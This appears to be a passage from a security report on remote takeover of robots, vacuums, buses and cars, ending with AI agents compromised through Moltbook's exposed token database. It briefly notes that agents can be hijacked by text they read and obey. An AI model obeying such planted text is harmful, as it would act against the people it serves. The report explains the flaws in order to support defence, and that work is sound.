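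The robot contains a Linux computer whose root account can change any of its software. Every unit had the same root password. An owner could change it, but the next firmware update would restore the old one, according to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing. GCVE's *Hardcoded credentials in Yarbo robot firmware* (2026), a public vulnerability record covering all firmware up to version 2.3.9, says owners cannot change the credentials at all. Under either description, owners could not permanently replace the password.

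The waterworks that left the default password on their Unitronics controllers could have protected themselves by changing it, but any precautions a Yarbo owner took only helped until the next update arrived.

The robots also had a built-in remote access service that let Yarbo's engineers log in to diagnose faults and install upgrades. *CVE-2026-7413*, an advisory from AHA!, the group that assigned the CVE numbers, calls this service an undocumented backdoor. Every affected robot ran the service and restored it during normal start-up.

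Yarbo's servers were the other weak point. TechSpot reported that Makris got into the company's back end and could see information from about 11,000 robots, roughly 5,000 of them in the United States. He could drive a robot and watch through its cameras using only its serial number, which identifies the robot but doesn't prove that someone has permission to control it. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) explained that the messaging system had so little protection that anyone with one robot effectively had access to the worldwide fleet.

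An intruder could also collect owners' email addresses, their Wi-Fi passwords and the robots' GPS positions, which for a lawnmower usually reveal the owner's home address. TechRadar listed other attacks that it called theoretical, including starting the blades, searching nearby networks and assembling the robots into a botnet (a group of hijacked machines controlled together by an attacker). Makris noted that some robots operated near critical sites such as a major power plant. This would matter most if a mower shared a network with important systems, but the reports include no such case.

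AHA! estimated the remote access flaw's CVSS severity score at 7.2 out of 10, below the threshold for critical. The score is lower because an attacker needs an administrator's username and password to use the service. An otherwise identical flaw that needed no login would score 9.8. Every Yarbo had the same password, so the login requirement offered very little protection, but CVSS rates each flaw separately, so the shared password didn't raise the score.

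### A reporter in the mower's path

The Verge's reporter Sean Hollister tested Yarbo's security claims by lying down in front of one of its mowers outside a family home in upstate New York. Makris was steering the mower from Germany, with its blades off. TechRadar, quoting The Verge's report, describes the mower's camera turning as Makris moved it around.

Malwarebytes reported instead that Makris had his own mower run him over. The Verge's account is more likely to be right, since its reporter took part in the test and Makris was on another continent.

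The test showed that someone could control the movement of a heavy machine from thousands of miles away. The blades were off, so the test couldn't show whether they would have kept turning when the mower reached a person. Because the mower is built to cut grass, an intruder who can drive it can probably start the blades too, unless a sensor on the mower prevents it.

The emergency stop might not have helped. Malwarebytes reported that an intruder could re-arm the mower after someone had used the stop, and TechSpot wrote that Makris could restart a unit while the owner activated the emergency shutdown. Overriding the emergency stop is the highest of the five levels of control.

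Yarbo's emergency stop seems to have been much easier to defeat than the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, because the robot accepted a remote command that cleared it. A stop button protects people only if the machine stays stopped until someone standing beside it decides it is safe to continue. Yarbo could ensure this with a button that physically cuts power to the wheels and blades and that nobody can reset over a network.

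### Yarbo's reply and the fixes

SlashGear reported that Yarbo first replied that the remote access was deliberate. The Verge described emails in which the company tried to assure Makris that nobody could abuse it. The access was deliberate, and engineers may well need to log in to a broken mower in someone's garden, but this didn't address Makris's complaint. Yarbo had secured the access with a password that anyone could learn from a single robot.

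The company later changed its position, and its Security Center called the core technical findings accurate and said it had started rolling out fixes, according to a consumer technology column carried by the radio station WFMD and Fox News. The column put the number of affected robots at roughly 6,000, well below the 11,000 in other reports. The reports do not explain either figure well enough to reconcile them. The larger may include every robot registered on the servers, and the smaller only those in use or still unrepaired.

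Yarbo could improve security on its servers without help from owners, but it had to update each robot to replace the shared password. The robots' software was still unpatched when SlashGear published its article. TechRadar reported that Yarbo had made some fixes and would keep its own remote access. It is unclear whether every robot now has its own password.

### The DJI Romo and one owner's token

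In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned it. Fortune (2026), citing Popular Science, reported that the servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

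DJI's servers evidently authenticated the token but didn't check which vacuums it covered. Azdoufal's token was real, so he didn't have to forge anything or guess a password. The same flaw in Kia's dealer portal had earlier let any registered dealer take control of any Kia.

He found he could watch live video from strangers' homes, switch on microphones and compile floor plans. Fortune's account doesn't mention him driving anyone else's vacuum, but he presumably could have, since he had built his program to steer one and the servers accepted him as the owner of the others. A vacuum cleaner is unlikely to injure anyone, though, and most owners would worry more about the camera.

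Reports differ on the number of vacuums. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* gives 6,700, which fits Fortune's "nearly 7,000". TechSpot's figure of over 10,000 DJI devices may include products other than vacuums.

Azdoufal reported the fault to The Verge and did not exploit it. DJI issued updates on 8 and 10 February, though SlashGear noted that some security concerns remained. Azdoufal received a $30,000 reward. He had found the vulnerability by accident while using his own vacuum in a slightly unusual way. DJI could have found it by testing whether one customer's token would give access to another customer's vacuum.

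### Shark's certificates

Shark's vacuums had a similar fault that affected far more machines. Each connected vacuum used its own digital certificate to identify itself to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud platform that carried its messages. This is better than Yarbo's shared password because the maker can tell the machines apart and cancel one certificate without affecting the rest.

SharkNinja set the permissions on its Shark vacuums' certificates far too broadly. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 took a vacuum apart and found that its certificate could send and receive messages for any Shark device in the same AWS region, as Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains. The only limit was that the certificate would not have worked in another region, because AWS divides its data centres into regions that it keeps separate.

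AWS could verify which vacuum a certificate belonged to, but it then followed SharkNinja's rules, which allowed that vacuum to command the others. Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State calls this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026).

An attacker could buy a vacuum and extract its certificate. Manufacturers therefore have to assume that strangers will extract any credentials in a product, and give each credential as little access as possible. Sky-Go had found the same weakness in Mercedes cars, whose certificates gave access to some of the company's back-end servers.

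The researcher tested the attack on two vacuums he had bought. With the certificate from one, he could run commands with full privileges on the other. On models with the right hardware, an intruder could also see the live camera feed, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password, which the vacuum kept unencrypted. This went further than the Romo fault as reported, because full privileges also allow an intruder to change the software.

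tokay0 also monitored a single AWS region for a full day, and over 1.5 million Shark serial numbers appeared there. Roughly 674,000 of those vacuums responded in a way that suggested they had the command feature. That figure is a reasonable estimate of how many vacuums in the region might have accepted a stranger's commands, though tokay0 demonstrated this on only one machine. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) stresses that it is not a count of hacked vacuums. CyberInsider wrote that millions of vacuums might be vulnerable, which is possible if the other regions were similar, but tokay0's observations don't establish it.

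According to Tom's Hardware, tokay0 told SharkNinja about the flaw on 1 March 2026. The company acknowledged the report that month but had not fixed the flaw when he published his method on 13 July, well after the customary 90-day disclosure deadline. He recorded a fix on 20 July. SharkNinja then told Tom's Hardware, and later Vacuum Wars (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026), that it had "completely addressed" the problem.

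The fix came 20 weeks after the report and one week after publication. SharkNinja may have needed time to check that narrower permissions would not disconnect vacuums already in use, but the timing suggests that publicity sped up the fix. Publication also meant that anyone could read the details of the flaw for a week before it was fixed, while owners could do little to protect themselves except disconnect the vacuum. There is no public evidence that criminals exploited the flaw during that week.

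Once SharkNinja corrected the permissions in the cloud, every vacuum was protected without its owner installing anything. The fix was harder for ECOVACS, another manufacturer, because the faults were in the machines and each affected vacuum needed new software. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* describes vacuums and base stations that relied on a cryptographic key built into the product and didn't check the integrity of software updates they downloaded, so an attacker could send them a malicious one.

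### Unitree's robots in 2025

On 20 September 2025, Kevin Finisterre and Makris, who later investigated Yarbo, published UniPwn, an attack that gave complete control of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* lists the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1.

The weakness was in the feature that connects a new robot to Wi-Fi. The robot has no keyboard, so the owner's phone sends it the network's details over Bluetooth. The robot needs to check that the phone belongs to someone allowed to set it up, and then treat whatever it receives as text rather than as commands to run.

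Unitree's robots relied on cryptographic keys that the company had hard-coded into its products, so the robots could not distinguish an owner from anyone else who had found the keys. The initial check on a new connection was also easy to pass. The robot then did not handle incoming text safely, so an attacker could hide a command in it that the robot's computer would run with full privileges.

BeyondMachines lists four CVE numbers for these faults, with severity scores of 4.7, 5.0, 7.3 and 8.2. None is rated critical, but together the faults gave a stranger complete control of a humanoid robot. As with Yarbo, anyone who ranked repairs by individual score could have given these a low priority.

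Hackaday (2025) called UniPwn one of the first public exploits to affect an entire robotic product line. BeyondMachines warned that an attacker could turn robots used by police or soldiers against their operators, and wrote that China's army has deployed Unitree robots. Neither source reports a malicious attack.

### UniBLEed in 2026

On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, another way to take over the G1. He had studied the EDU version, with firmware up to 1.5.2. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two independent routes to full control, one from a nearby network and the other from Bluetooth range. The Bluetooth route needed no password and no pairing, the step in which two devices agree to trust each other. It gave an attacker control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and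 speakers.

The robot still accepted setup messages from anyone nearby, but an attacker also needed the robot's secret key, which Unitree kept on a cloud service. That service would give the key to any logged-in Unitree account without checking whether the account holder owned the robot.

Unitree seems to have improved on the design that UniPwn exploited. Keeping a separate key for each robot on a server is much safer than hard-coding keys into the products, provided that the server checks that whoever requests a key owns the robot. Without that check, anyone with an account could get the key to someone else's robot. DJI's servers had lacked the same check.

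| Product | Credential | What it should have opened | What it opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarbo yard robot | Root password | One robot, for authorised staff | Every unit |
| DJI Romo | An owner's token | That owner's vacuum | Nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries |
| Shark vacuums | One vacuum's certificate | That vacuum's own messages | Other Shark vacuums in the same AWS region |
| Unitree robots, 2025 | Keys hard-coded by the maker | Setup by the robot's owner | Affected robots in Bluetooth range |
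| Unitree G1 EDU, 2026 | Any Unitree account | The account holder's own robots | The secret keys of other people's robots |

A shared password or key is usually harder to fix than a missing server check, because the manufacturer has to replace it in every machine. Shark and Unitree both fixed their missing checks centrally. Missing checks are also easy to overlook, because everything works normally for customers who access only their own robots.

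### Spread from one robot to the next

An attacker who takes over a robot through UniPwn or UniBLEed could use its Bluetooth radio to attack other robots. Makris and Finisterre said that an infected robot could scan for other Unitree robots within range and compromise them automatically. Software that spreads this way, without anyone directing each step, is called a worm.

Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* points out that Laflamme tested the attack on just two robots in the same room. His test is good evidence that one robot can pass the attack to another, but it gives little indication of whether the attack would spread through a chain of 50, in which some robots would be switched off, out of range or running different firmware. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* similarly notes that UniPwn's spread would depend on how owners had configured, updated and operated their robots.

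Bluetooth's short range is a serious obstacle for such a worm. Unlike the Jeeps on Sprint's network, a Unitree robot in one laboratory can't reach another across town by Bluetooth. The risk is highest where dozens of robots are close together, as in a warehouse or on a campus. A robot taken to a trade fair, for example, could carry the infection between sites, though nobody has reported this.

The 2026 worm also seems to have depended on Unitree's servers. If an infected robot needs a secret key for each new victim, it has to get one from the cloud service, which can reject the request. Unitree's ownership check should therefore have stopped the spread even among robots with old firmware, although keys that an attacker had collected before July might still have worked. The 2025 worm did not depend on the servers, because the keys it needed were built into Unitree's products.

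### Unitree's conduct

In 2025, Makris and Finisterre published details of the attack while the robots' owners still had no update to fix the flaw. Hackaday called the lead-up to publication "a familiar one", in which researchers find a flaw, try to report it privately and end up announcing it themselves.

Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, within about two months of Laflamme's report and before he published. It paid him $6,700 in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). He praised the company's security team for responding quickly.

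Laflamme had received money from Unitree, but his praise also has a factual basis, since the company changed its servers before the flaw became public. Unitree took longer to fix the robots themselves. On 28 August, The Hacker News could find no firmware version that Unitree had confirmed as fixed. Laflamme says Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 four days later. It reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not checked this.

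It isn't known why Unitree behaved differently the second time. The publicity over UniPwn may have persuaded it to take such reports more seriously, or Laflamme may have reached the right people. Two cases are too few to show that the company has changed its practice.

### The Robotic Hacking Community's database

These cases became known because researchers chose to examine particular products. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a broader, open database of publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November.

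| Measure | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
| Robot records attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot records that could have serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The security company VicOne helped to build the database and has close ties to the group. On CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, the group says that researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 organise its hacking village. VicOne also sells security products to robot makers and operators, according to its product page, so it benefits if customers believe that robots are easy to attack. This is a reason to read the figures carefully, but the database is open and draws on public records, so other people can check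 the counts.

The 79.1% figure covers 1,134 records, including drones and AI software, and only 255 of them are specific to robots. Of the other 20.9%, just eight records described attacks that required someone to touch the machine. Most of the rest presumably described attacks by someone who could already run software on the system. The 65.5% figure is more informative about robots because it excludes attacks that need a login or a mistake by the user.

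Like the counts of car flaws, the database covers only weaknesses that somebody found and published, so it can't show what share of robots are vulnerable. Researchers may prefer to look for remote flaws, which are more alarming and earn larger rewards. A physical flaw, such as a loose panel that exposes a robot's wiring, is less likely to get a CVE number.

Among the AI software records, 90% had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 49.8% of the robot records. The true share of repaired robot flaws is probably higher, because a robot maker can change its servers without announcing it. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can see when its developers correct a fault.

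Security flaws in robots often require new software on every machine, and some never get it. Spain's cybersecurity agency, for example, reported no solution for three flaws in the Ghost Robotics Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces. Even a published fix may not reach the robots if factories have to install it themselves, as with the Universal Robots patch covered in TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*.

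The safety ratings have the weakest support. The group judged that 81 of the robot records could have serious physical effects, but it stresses that this is its own analysis, not a count of proven attacks. That judgement depends on details that vulnerability records rarely include, such as the robot's weight, whether people work near it and whether its stop button cuts the power directly. VicOne also ran a contest at DEF CON in which 16 teams tried to change robots' behaviour under controlled conditions, and they solved nearly every core challenge at least once. But organisers normally design contest challenges to be solvable, so the results are weak evidence of how often an attacker could make a working robot hurt someone.

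## Remote access held by manufacturers and operators

In 2022, during the war in Ukraine, a tractor manufacturer disabled some of its stolen vehicles using remote access it had kept, so it didn't need to break into them. *Connected and Automated Vehicles EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026) describes the case. The report comes from the NIS Cooperation Group, through which EU member states cooperate on cybersecurity. It also lists Stellantis, Ford, Volvo, Nissan and BMW among the companies whose anti-theft services can remotely disable a car or some of its features.

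These companies normally act with the owner's consent and alongside the police. But an intruder can also use a manufacturer's access, as Subaru's staff portal showed. A manufacturer could misuse that access itself, or a government could force it to do so. In each case, the vehicle would carry out the command because it would arrive through the proper channel with genuine credentials.

### Ruter's test of a Yutong bus

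In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region of Akershus, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals couldn't reach them. The buses were a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. The "Lion Cage" test took place at Franzefoss in Sandvika, according to Bus-News, and on 14 August, according to a photo caption carried by Newsday.

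Ruter tested electric buses to find out whether anyone could use them for surveillance or interfere with them remotely. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the cameras had no internet connection, so the buses could not transmit pictures.

The Yutong bus had a mobile connection through a Romanian SIM card. Yutong could use it to reach each bus individually for software updates and diagnostics, and the connection also gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates.

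Ruter did not report an actual shutdown. Thubron (2025) pointed out in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* that Ruter also gave no evidence that Yutong had ever tried to control a bus. Ruter's summary mentions the battery and power supply but not the steering or brakes. Losing power in traffic can be dangerous, as the Jeep demonstration showed, but being able to cut the power gives much less control than being able to drive the bus.

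The comparison between the two buses also provides little evidence of a difference between Chinese and Dutch buses in general. Ruter compared a new bus with one three years older, and manufacturers have been adding over-the-air updates over time. A new VDL bus might have had a similar connection.

Others described the result more strongly than Ruter did. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) said the test showed that the manufacturer could turn the buses off, though it also quoted Ruter's qualifier, "in theory". A social media post reproduced by Thubron claimed that Yutong could "remotely detonate" its buses, which Ruter's account does not support. Even the NIS Cooperation Group wrote that Ruter had found an "undisclosed functionality" for stopping the bus, whereas Ruter described access for updates and diagnostics that somebody could exploit.

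Ruter's experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software update platform that Yutong uses. The platform's provider has since fixed them. This finding received less attention but may matter more, because it suggests that someone other than Yutong might have been able to misuse the connection. Ruter doesn't say what an intruder could have done with the flaws.

The bus was fairly easy to protect because its systems had little connection with one another and only one route linked its critical functions to the outside world. Ruter could block that route to isolate the bus, or delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reached the vehicle. Ruter said it was putting such measures in place and would set stricter security requirements for future purchases.

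Ruter expects this to get harder. It compared the buses' current functions to those of a 2016 car and warned that driver assistance and autonomy would increase the risk. A bus that needs a constant connection to operate would be difficult to disconnect without taking it out of service.

### Yutong's denial

Yutong said remote control of its buses was "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it sent updates only with the operator's explicit approval. It said these updates covered comfort, the driver's interface and diagnostics, but not the vehicle control systems, and that only local operators managed features such as preheating the cabin.

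In a statement to NBC News, Yutong added that it encrypted vehicle data, stored it in an Amazon Web Services data centre and used it only for maintenance and improvements. It said nobody could access it without the customer's authorisation. The statement addressed privacy, which was the less worrying part of Ruter's findings.

Ruter found a route from the mobile network to the battery and power controls, whereas Yutong said its updates did not affect control systems. Both accounts could be partly right if Yutong's ordinary updates do not reach those systems but the connection would allow others to. Settling the disagreement would require a technical examination that both sides could check.

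The protection offered by the promise to ask for approval also depends on whether the bus or Yutong's servers check for it. An intruder on the servers would still face an obstacle if the bus refuses updates until its operator agrees, but if the servers make the check, anyone who controls them could presumably skip it.

### Inquiries in Denmark, Britain, Singapore and Australia

Danish authorities opened an inquiry soon after Ruter published its results. Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports* counted 469 Chinese-made buses under Movia, the country's largest public transport company. Movia's chief operating officer, Jeppe Gaard, said that any electric bus or car with online software could in principle be deactivated remotely. By mid-November Movia was reviewing its own and its bus operators' risk assessments, including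 the risk of deactivation, according to the Copenhagen city administration's note *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025).

In September 2026 Movia released an assessment by the consultancy EY. Movia said the assessment gave no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk, and Yutong's answers on software updates matched the requirements completely. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) reported that EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses. The assessment therefore can't resolve a dispute about what a bus's mobile connection can reach. Movia said it would seek clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and incident reporting.

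In the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (May 2026), Heidi Alexander put the number of Yutong buses in England at just over 600. That is about 2% of all buses but roughly 12% of the 5,000 electric ones. She said that technicians update them in a workshop, not remotely, and that officials found this in line with the government's security expectations. Workshop updates remove one means of remote access, but they don't by themselves rule out a separate connection for diagnostics.

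Transport Canberra similarly said that technicians install updates on site, according to Supercar Blondie's *Australia launches investigation into Chinese electric bus fleet*, but its buses keep a connection for monitoring performance and maintenance. Security experts replied that an operator can't realistically inspect every line of code its technicians install. The same objection applies to Ruter's plan to examine updates before they reach the bus. Ruter may be able to see that an update is coming, and perhaps what it contains, without knowing everything it would do.

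The MP Joan Pereira asked how Singapore's transport authority independently ensures that remote controls are off, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Maintenance, Performance Optimisation and Control Deactivations of Electric Public Bus Fleets* (2026). EconoTimes reported that manufacturers had assured the ministry that existing buses lacked remote-command capabilities, and that independent technical assessments were under way. Those assessments would be more useful than the assurances because they could test the claim that Yutong and Ruter dispute.

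### Driverless taxis and the people who assist them

Unlike a bus, a driverless taxi has no driver who can stop it or help passengers off if something goes wrong, so its operator needs a way to help remotely when the car gets stuck.

In remote assistance, a person advises the car's software, which still steers and brakes. For example, a car that has stopped behind a parked lorry might send pictures to a control room, where an assistant confirms that it may go round. The software can reject advice that would cause a collision. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over the network while watching video from the car, so a delay or a lost connection can be dangerous even if nobody has broken in.

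The harm an intruder could do with a stolen staff account depends on whether it belongs to a remote assistant or a remote driver. An intruder with an assistant's account could presumably send taxis the wrong way or leave them blocking a junction, but the cars should still brake for pedestrians. A remote driver's account would give the intruder direct control of the car's motion. The company's name for a role doesn't establish which kind of access it has. If an "assistant" can override the car's assessment of whether the road is clear, the role is much closer to driving.

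Someone who could change the cars' software would have more power than either kind of staff member, because they could alter how the whole fleet drives. An ordinary fault shows how much the cars depend on shared software. In November 2026, US regulators were investigating whether a software fix at the driverless taxi company Waymo had worked, because reports of its cars illegally passing stopped school buses had continued. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported that the investigation covered nearly 2,900 taxis.

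Taxis that run the same software can repeat a mistake, such as ignoring a school bus, across the fleet until the operator finds a fix that works. A human driver who makes that mistake is a danger at one stop. The Waymo case involved no intruder, and the cars kept running, but an intruder who gained control of the update system could deliberately exploit the fleet's dependence on shared software.

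The NIS Cooperation Group describes no malicious takeover of a driverless taxi. It wrote in January 2026 that nobody had recorded a direct attack on a vehicle's onboard AI, though it considered such attacks plausible. It also warned that the complexity of these systems would make an attack hard to prove, so the lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence that none have happened than for a simpler machine. The real incidents it found in manufacturers' back ends mainly involved stolen or accidentally exposed data.

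Researchers have fooled driving systems without gaining access to them. In 2020 they hid brief images of road signs in an advertisement on a digital billboard, which made one manufacturer's autopilot stop suddenly in the middle of the road. They also made it brake for a projected image of a pedestrian. In 2025 another team showed that it could feed false readings to a car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, from 110 metres away while the car travelled at 60 km/h. The attacker in these cases misleads the car but can't command it, so the attacks aren't remote takeovers. They also affect only cars nearby, whereas a false update could reach a whole fleet. However, a driverless taxi has no driver to notice that the pedestrian isn't real, so it depends on its software to recognise the deception.

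### The EU's risk assessment

The NIS Cooperation Group assessed connected and automated vehicles with the European Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Experts from the member states identified 107 risks and rated the likelihood and impact of each. The group singled out 14 with critical impact and medium likelihood, the highest combination any risk received.

| Area | Top risks | An example |
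|---|---|---|
| Decision-making systems | 3 | A hostile country tampers with a driving system during its training |
| Vehicle control systems | 3 | An attacker makes the batteries overheat and burn |
| Sensors | 2 | An attacker uses a sensor to get into other systems |
| Cloud and back end | 2 | An attacker sends malicious software in an over-the-air update |
| Suppliers | 2 | A hostile country forces a manufacturer to sabotage its own vehicles |
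| Communications | 1 | An attacker uses a connection to reach other systems |
| Charging | 1 | An attacker overcharges a battery, which could explode |

These scores are rough expert judgements, and there is no record of past attacks against which to test most of them. For example, experts gave the supplier risks a medium likelihood, but the group also calls such sabotage a "black swan" event that is "not highly likely". The harm these risks could do is a stronger reason to list them than their likelihood.

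The group thought existing vehicle approval rules addressed many of the 14 risks, provided companies apply them properly. UN regulations, for example, require manufacturers to manage cybersecurity and protect their update systems. But manufacturers verify the content of their own updates. This can protect against an outsider who tries to insert malicious code into an update, but it offers little protection if the manufacturer, willingly or under pressure, is the source of the code, because a valid signature would only confirm that the update came from the manufacturer.

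This gap exists wherever the manufacturer is based, but the group concentrated on "high-risk suppliers", companies that a foreign government or military might coerce. Ordinary manufacturers have strong reasons not to sabotage their customers, including the risk of lawsuits and the loss of their reputation. The group argued that those reasons may not be enough to deter a company whose government can compel it to cooperate.

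The assessment recommended that the Commission and member states find proportionate ways to reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers, especially for driving software, communications and controls that can receive remote updates. It also recommended that member states be able to exclude these suppliers from critical supply chains and promote the use of several vendors, and it called for manufacturers to secure their cloud systems better. The recommendations are not binding, and the assessment does not itself ban any supplier.

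### Whether to restrict suppliers by country

Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) argued for treating some countries differently in *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026). It accepted that the weaknesses Ruter found could exist in any modern bus, including diesel buses and buses from allied countries. It also thought Chinese actors were unlikely to launch direct cyberattacks against Chinese vehicle brands.

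The ministry is concerned about a crisis in which Norway would need buses to evacuate civilians and carry soldiers. The buses would then be more valuable targets, at a time when relations with a supplier's country might be at their worst. Manufacturers in allied countries may also use Chinese parts, but Norway's National Security Authority thinks sabotage is easier to arrange when nearly the whole supply chain, especially its later stages, is in a country with which Norway has no security cooperation.

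The Norwegian roads authority estimated that without new measures about 60% of the country's buses would come from such countries by 2033. Norway's zero-emission rules for city buses have contributed to this by favouring electric models, which Chinese companies make in large numbers. At that share, a digital attack on a single supplier could disable much of the fleet, and a supplier could cause similar trouble by withholding spare parts or software support.

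Nine members of parliament wanted to stop all public purchases of critical infrastructure, including Chinese buses, from countries without security cooperation with Norway, according to Stortinget's *Innstilling fra transport- og kommunikasjonskomiteen om Representantforslag*. In August 2026, the ministry proposed milder measures. Its draft guidance would encourage counties to buy a substantial share of their buses from countries that cooperate with Norway on security, and a new exemption would let security take priority over the zero-emission rule. Counties could already set security requirements when buying buses, but the ministry had indications that they seldom did. The consultation was due to close on 19 November.

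Critics reply that this singles out Chinese companies for something nearly everyone does. CleanTechnica (2025) argues that Yutong's remote access is standard in the industry, and that European manufacturers, which have been slower to electrify heavy vehicles, benefit when a security review becomes an argument for buying local. Nahverkehrs-praxis' *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'* is scornful of how Ruter publicised its test through the newspaper Aftenposten. Commercial motives are a reason to ask for better evidence than one summary of one test, although they don't make a security concern false.

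The Jeep, Kia and Subaru cases support much of this reply, because nobody needed a hostile government's help to take control of the cars. A city that replaced every Chinese bus with a European one would still depend on the security of the manufacturer's back-end systems and its employees' passwords.

But the reply deals mainly with stolen access. It doesn't address the concern that a government could order a manufacturer to misuse its own access, which a more secure login page wouldn't prevent. That concern doesn't depend much on whether Yutong is government-owned, as Thubron says, or private, as Nahverkehrs-praxis says, because a government can put pressure on either kind of company.

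Restrictions by country therefore address a narrower problem than their supporters sometimes imply. Two other measures would help against both coercion and theft. An operator that controls the bus's connection, as Ruter intends to, can block a harmful command whether it comes from the manufacturer or from someone who broke into the manufacturer's servers. Buying from several manufacturers limits how many buses any one manufacturer, or an intruder in its servers, could stop. A fleet bought entirely from one European company would have the same weakness as one bought entirely from Yutong.

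Norway's ministry is less confident than Ruter about the first measure. It wrote that too little is known to judge whether technical changes to the buses are possible or worthwhile, and it has asked the roads authority to find out what data the buses send. European vehicle rules may also limit what a single country can require.

Buying from more suppliers costs money. Movia estimated in August 2025 that choosing European electric buses over Chinese ones in future tenders would add 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year. Lunde (2025), writing for Norway's transport employers, said that the counties already lacked 1.5 billion kroner needed to keep their 2026 routes running and would need compensation. Lunde also wanted the security authority to say whether a safe limit on Chinese buses was 20, 40 or 60%, and whether it applied to each contract, each county or the whole country. A national limit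 of 40% could still leave one city with only one manufacturer's buses.

### A simulated takeover of a BYD

In a 2026 Australian demonstration, described in *BYD Shark 6* (2026), Fortify Labs researchers set out to simulate a carmaker's remote access to a vehicle and show how somebody could abuse it. They used a fully updated 2025 BYD Shark 6 that they owned, and the television programme Four Corners broadcast the result.

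The researchers stressed that their exercise did not include breaking into the car. They assumed that the manufacturer could already send it commands and updates. This is a reasonable way to study misuse by an insider, but it provides no evidence that an outsider could take over the same car or that BYD has ever abused its access.

BYD objected that the "hacker" had tapped into the car's wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). Fiat Chrysler made a similar complaint about the Jeep, but the objection is stronger against a simulation. The researchers overstated the manufacturer's power if they used a physical connection to do something BYD's servers can't, but the wiring makes little difference if it only stood in for commands that BYD could send over the mobile network.

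## AI agents taken over through databases and the text they read

Anyone who presents an AI agent's token can act as the agent through its online account, much as a car or bus carries out commands that arrive with the manufacturer's credentials. At the end of January 2026, a website called Moltbook was exposing 1.5 million of these tokens to its visitors.

An outsider can also misuse an agent without stealing anything, by writing text that the agent will read and obey. Cars and industrial controllers have no close equivalent to this weakness, which has proved much harder to fix than an open database.

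### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* dates its launch to 27 January 2026. The founder said publicly that AI had written all of its code.

Researchers at the security company Wiz found the fault within minutes while browsing as ordinary visitors, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. The code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser included a key to its database. Such keys are designed to be public. They only identify the database, and a separate set of access rules determines which records a visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so any visitor could use the key to read and change every record.

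DJI's servers had also accepted a valid credential without checking what it authorized. But an attacker needed to own a DJI vacuum to get one, while Moltbook sent its key to anyone who loaded the page.

Besides the tokens, the database contained about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not limit registrations and had no way to verify that an "agent" was an AI system. Many of the accounts were probably created by a script, so the 1.5 million figure overstates how many working assistants were at risk.

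With a token, an intruder could post and send messages as that agent. Wiz doesn't describe a way to get from a Moltbook token into the owner's computer, so the token itself gave control of only the account. But some private messages between agents contained unencrypted keys for other services, including OpenAI's. Closing the database would not have stopped anyone who had already copied those keys from using them.

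Outsiders could also alter records. Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and the first fix, at 23:29, protected the tokens. An hour later the researchers found that they could still edit any post on the site, and changed some to prove it. The maintainer blocked this at 00:44 and secured the last exposed tables at 01:00, just under three hours after the report. Wiz says it deleted the data it had accessed, but it can't say whether anyone else who found the fault did the same. At least one other researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found it independently.

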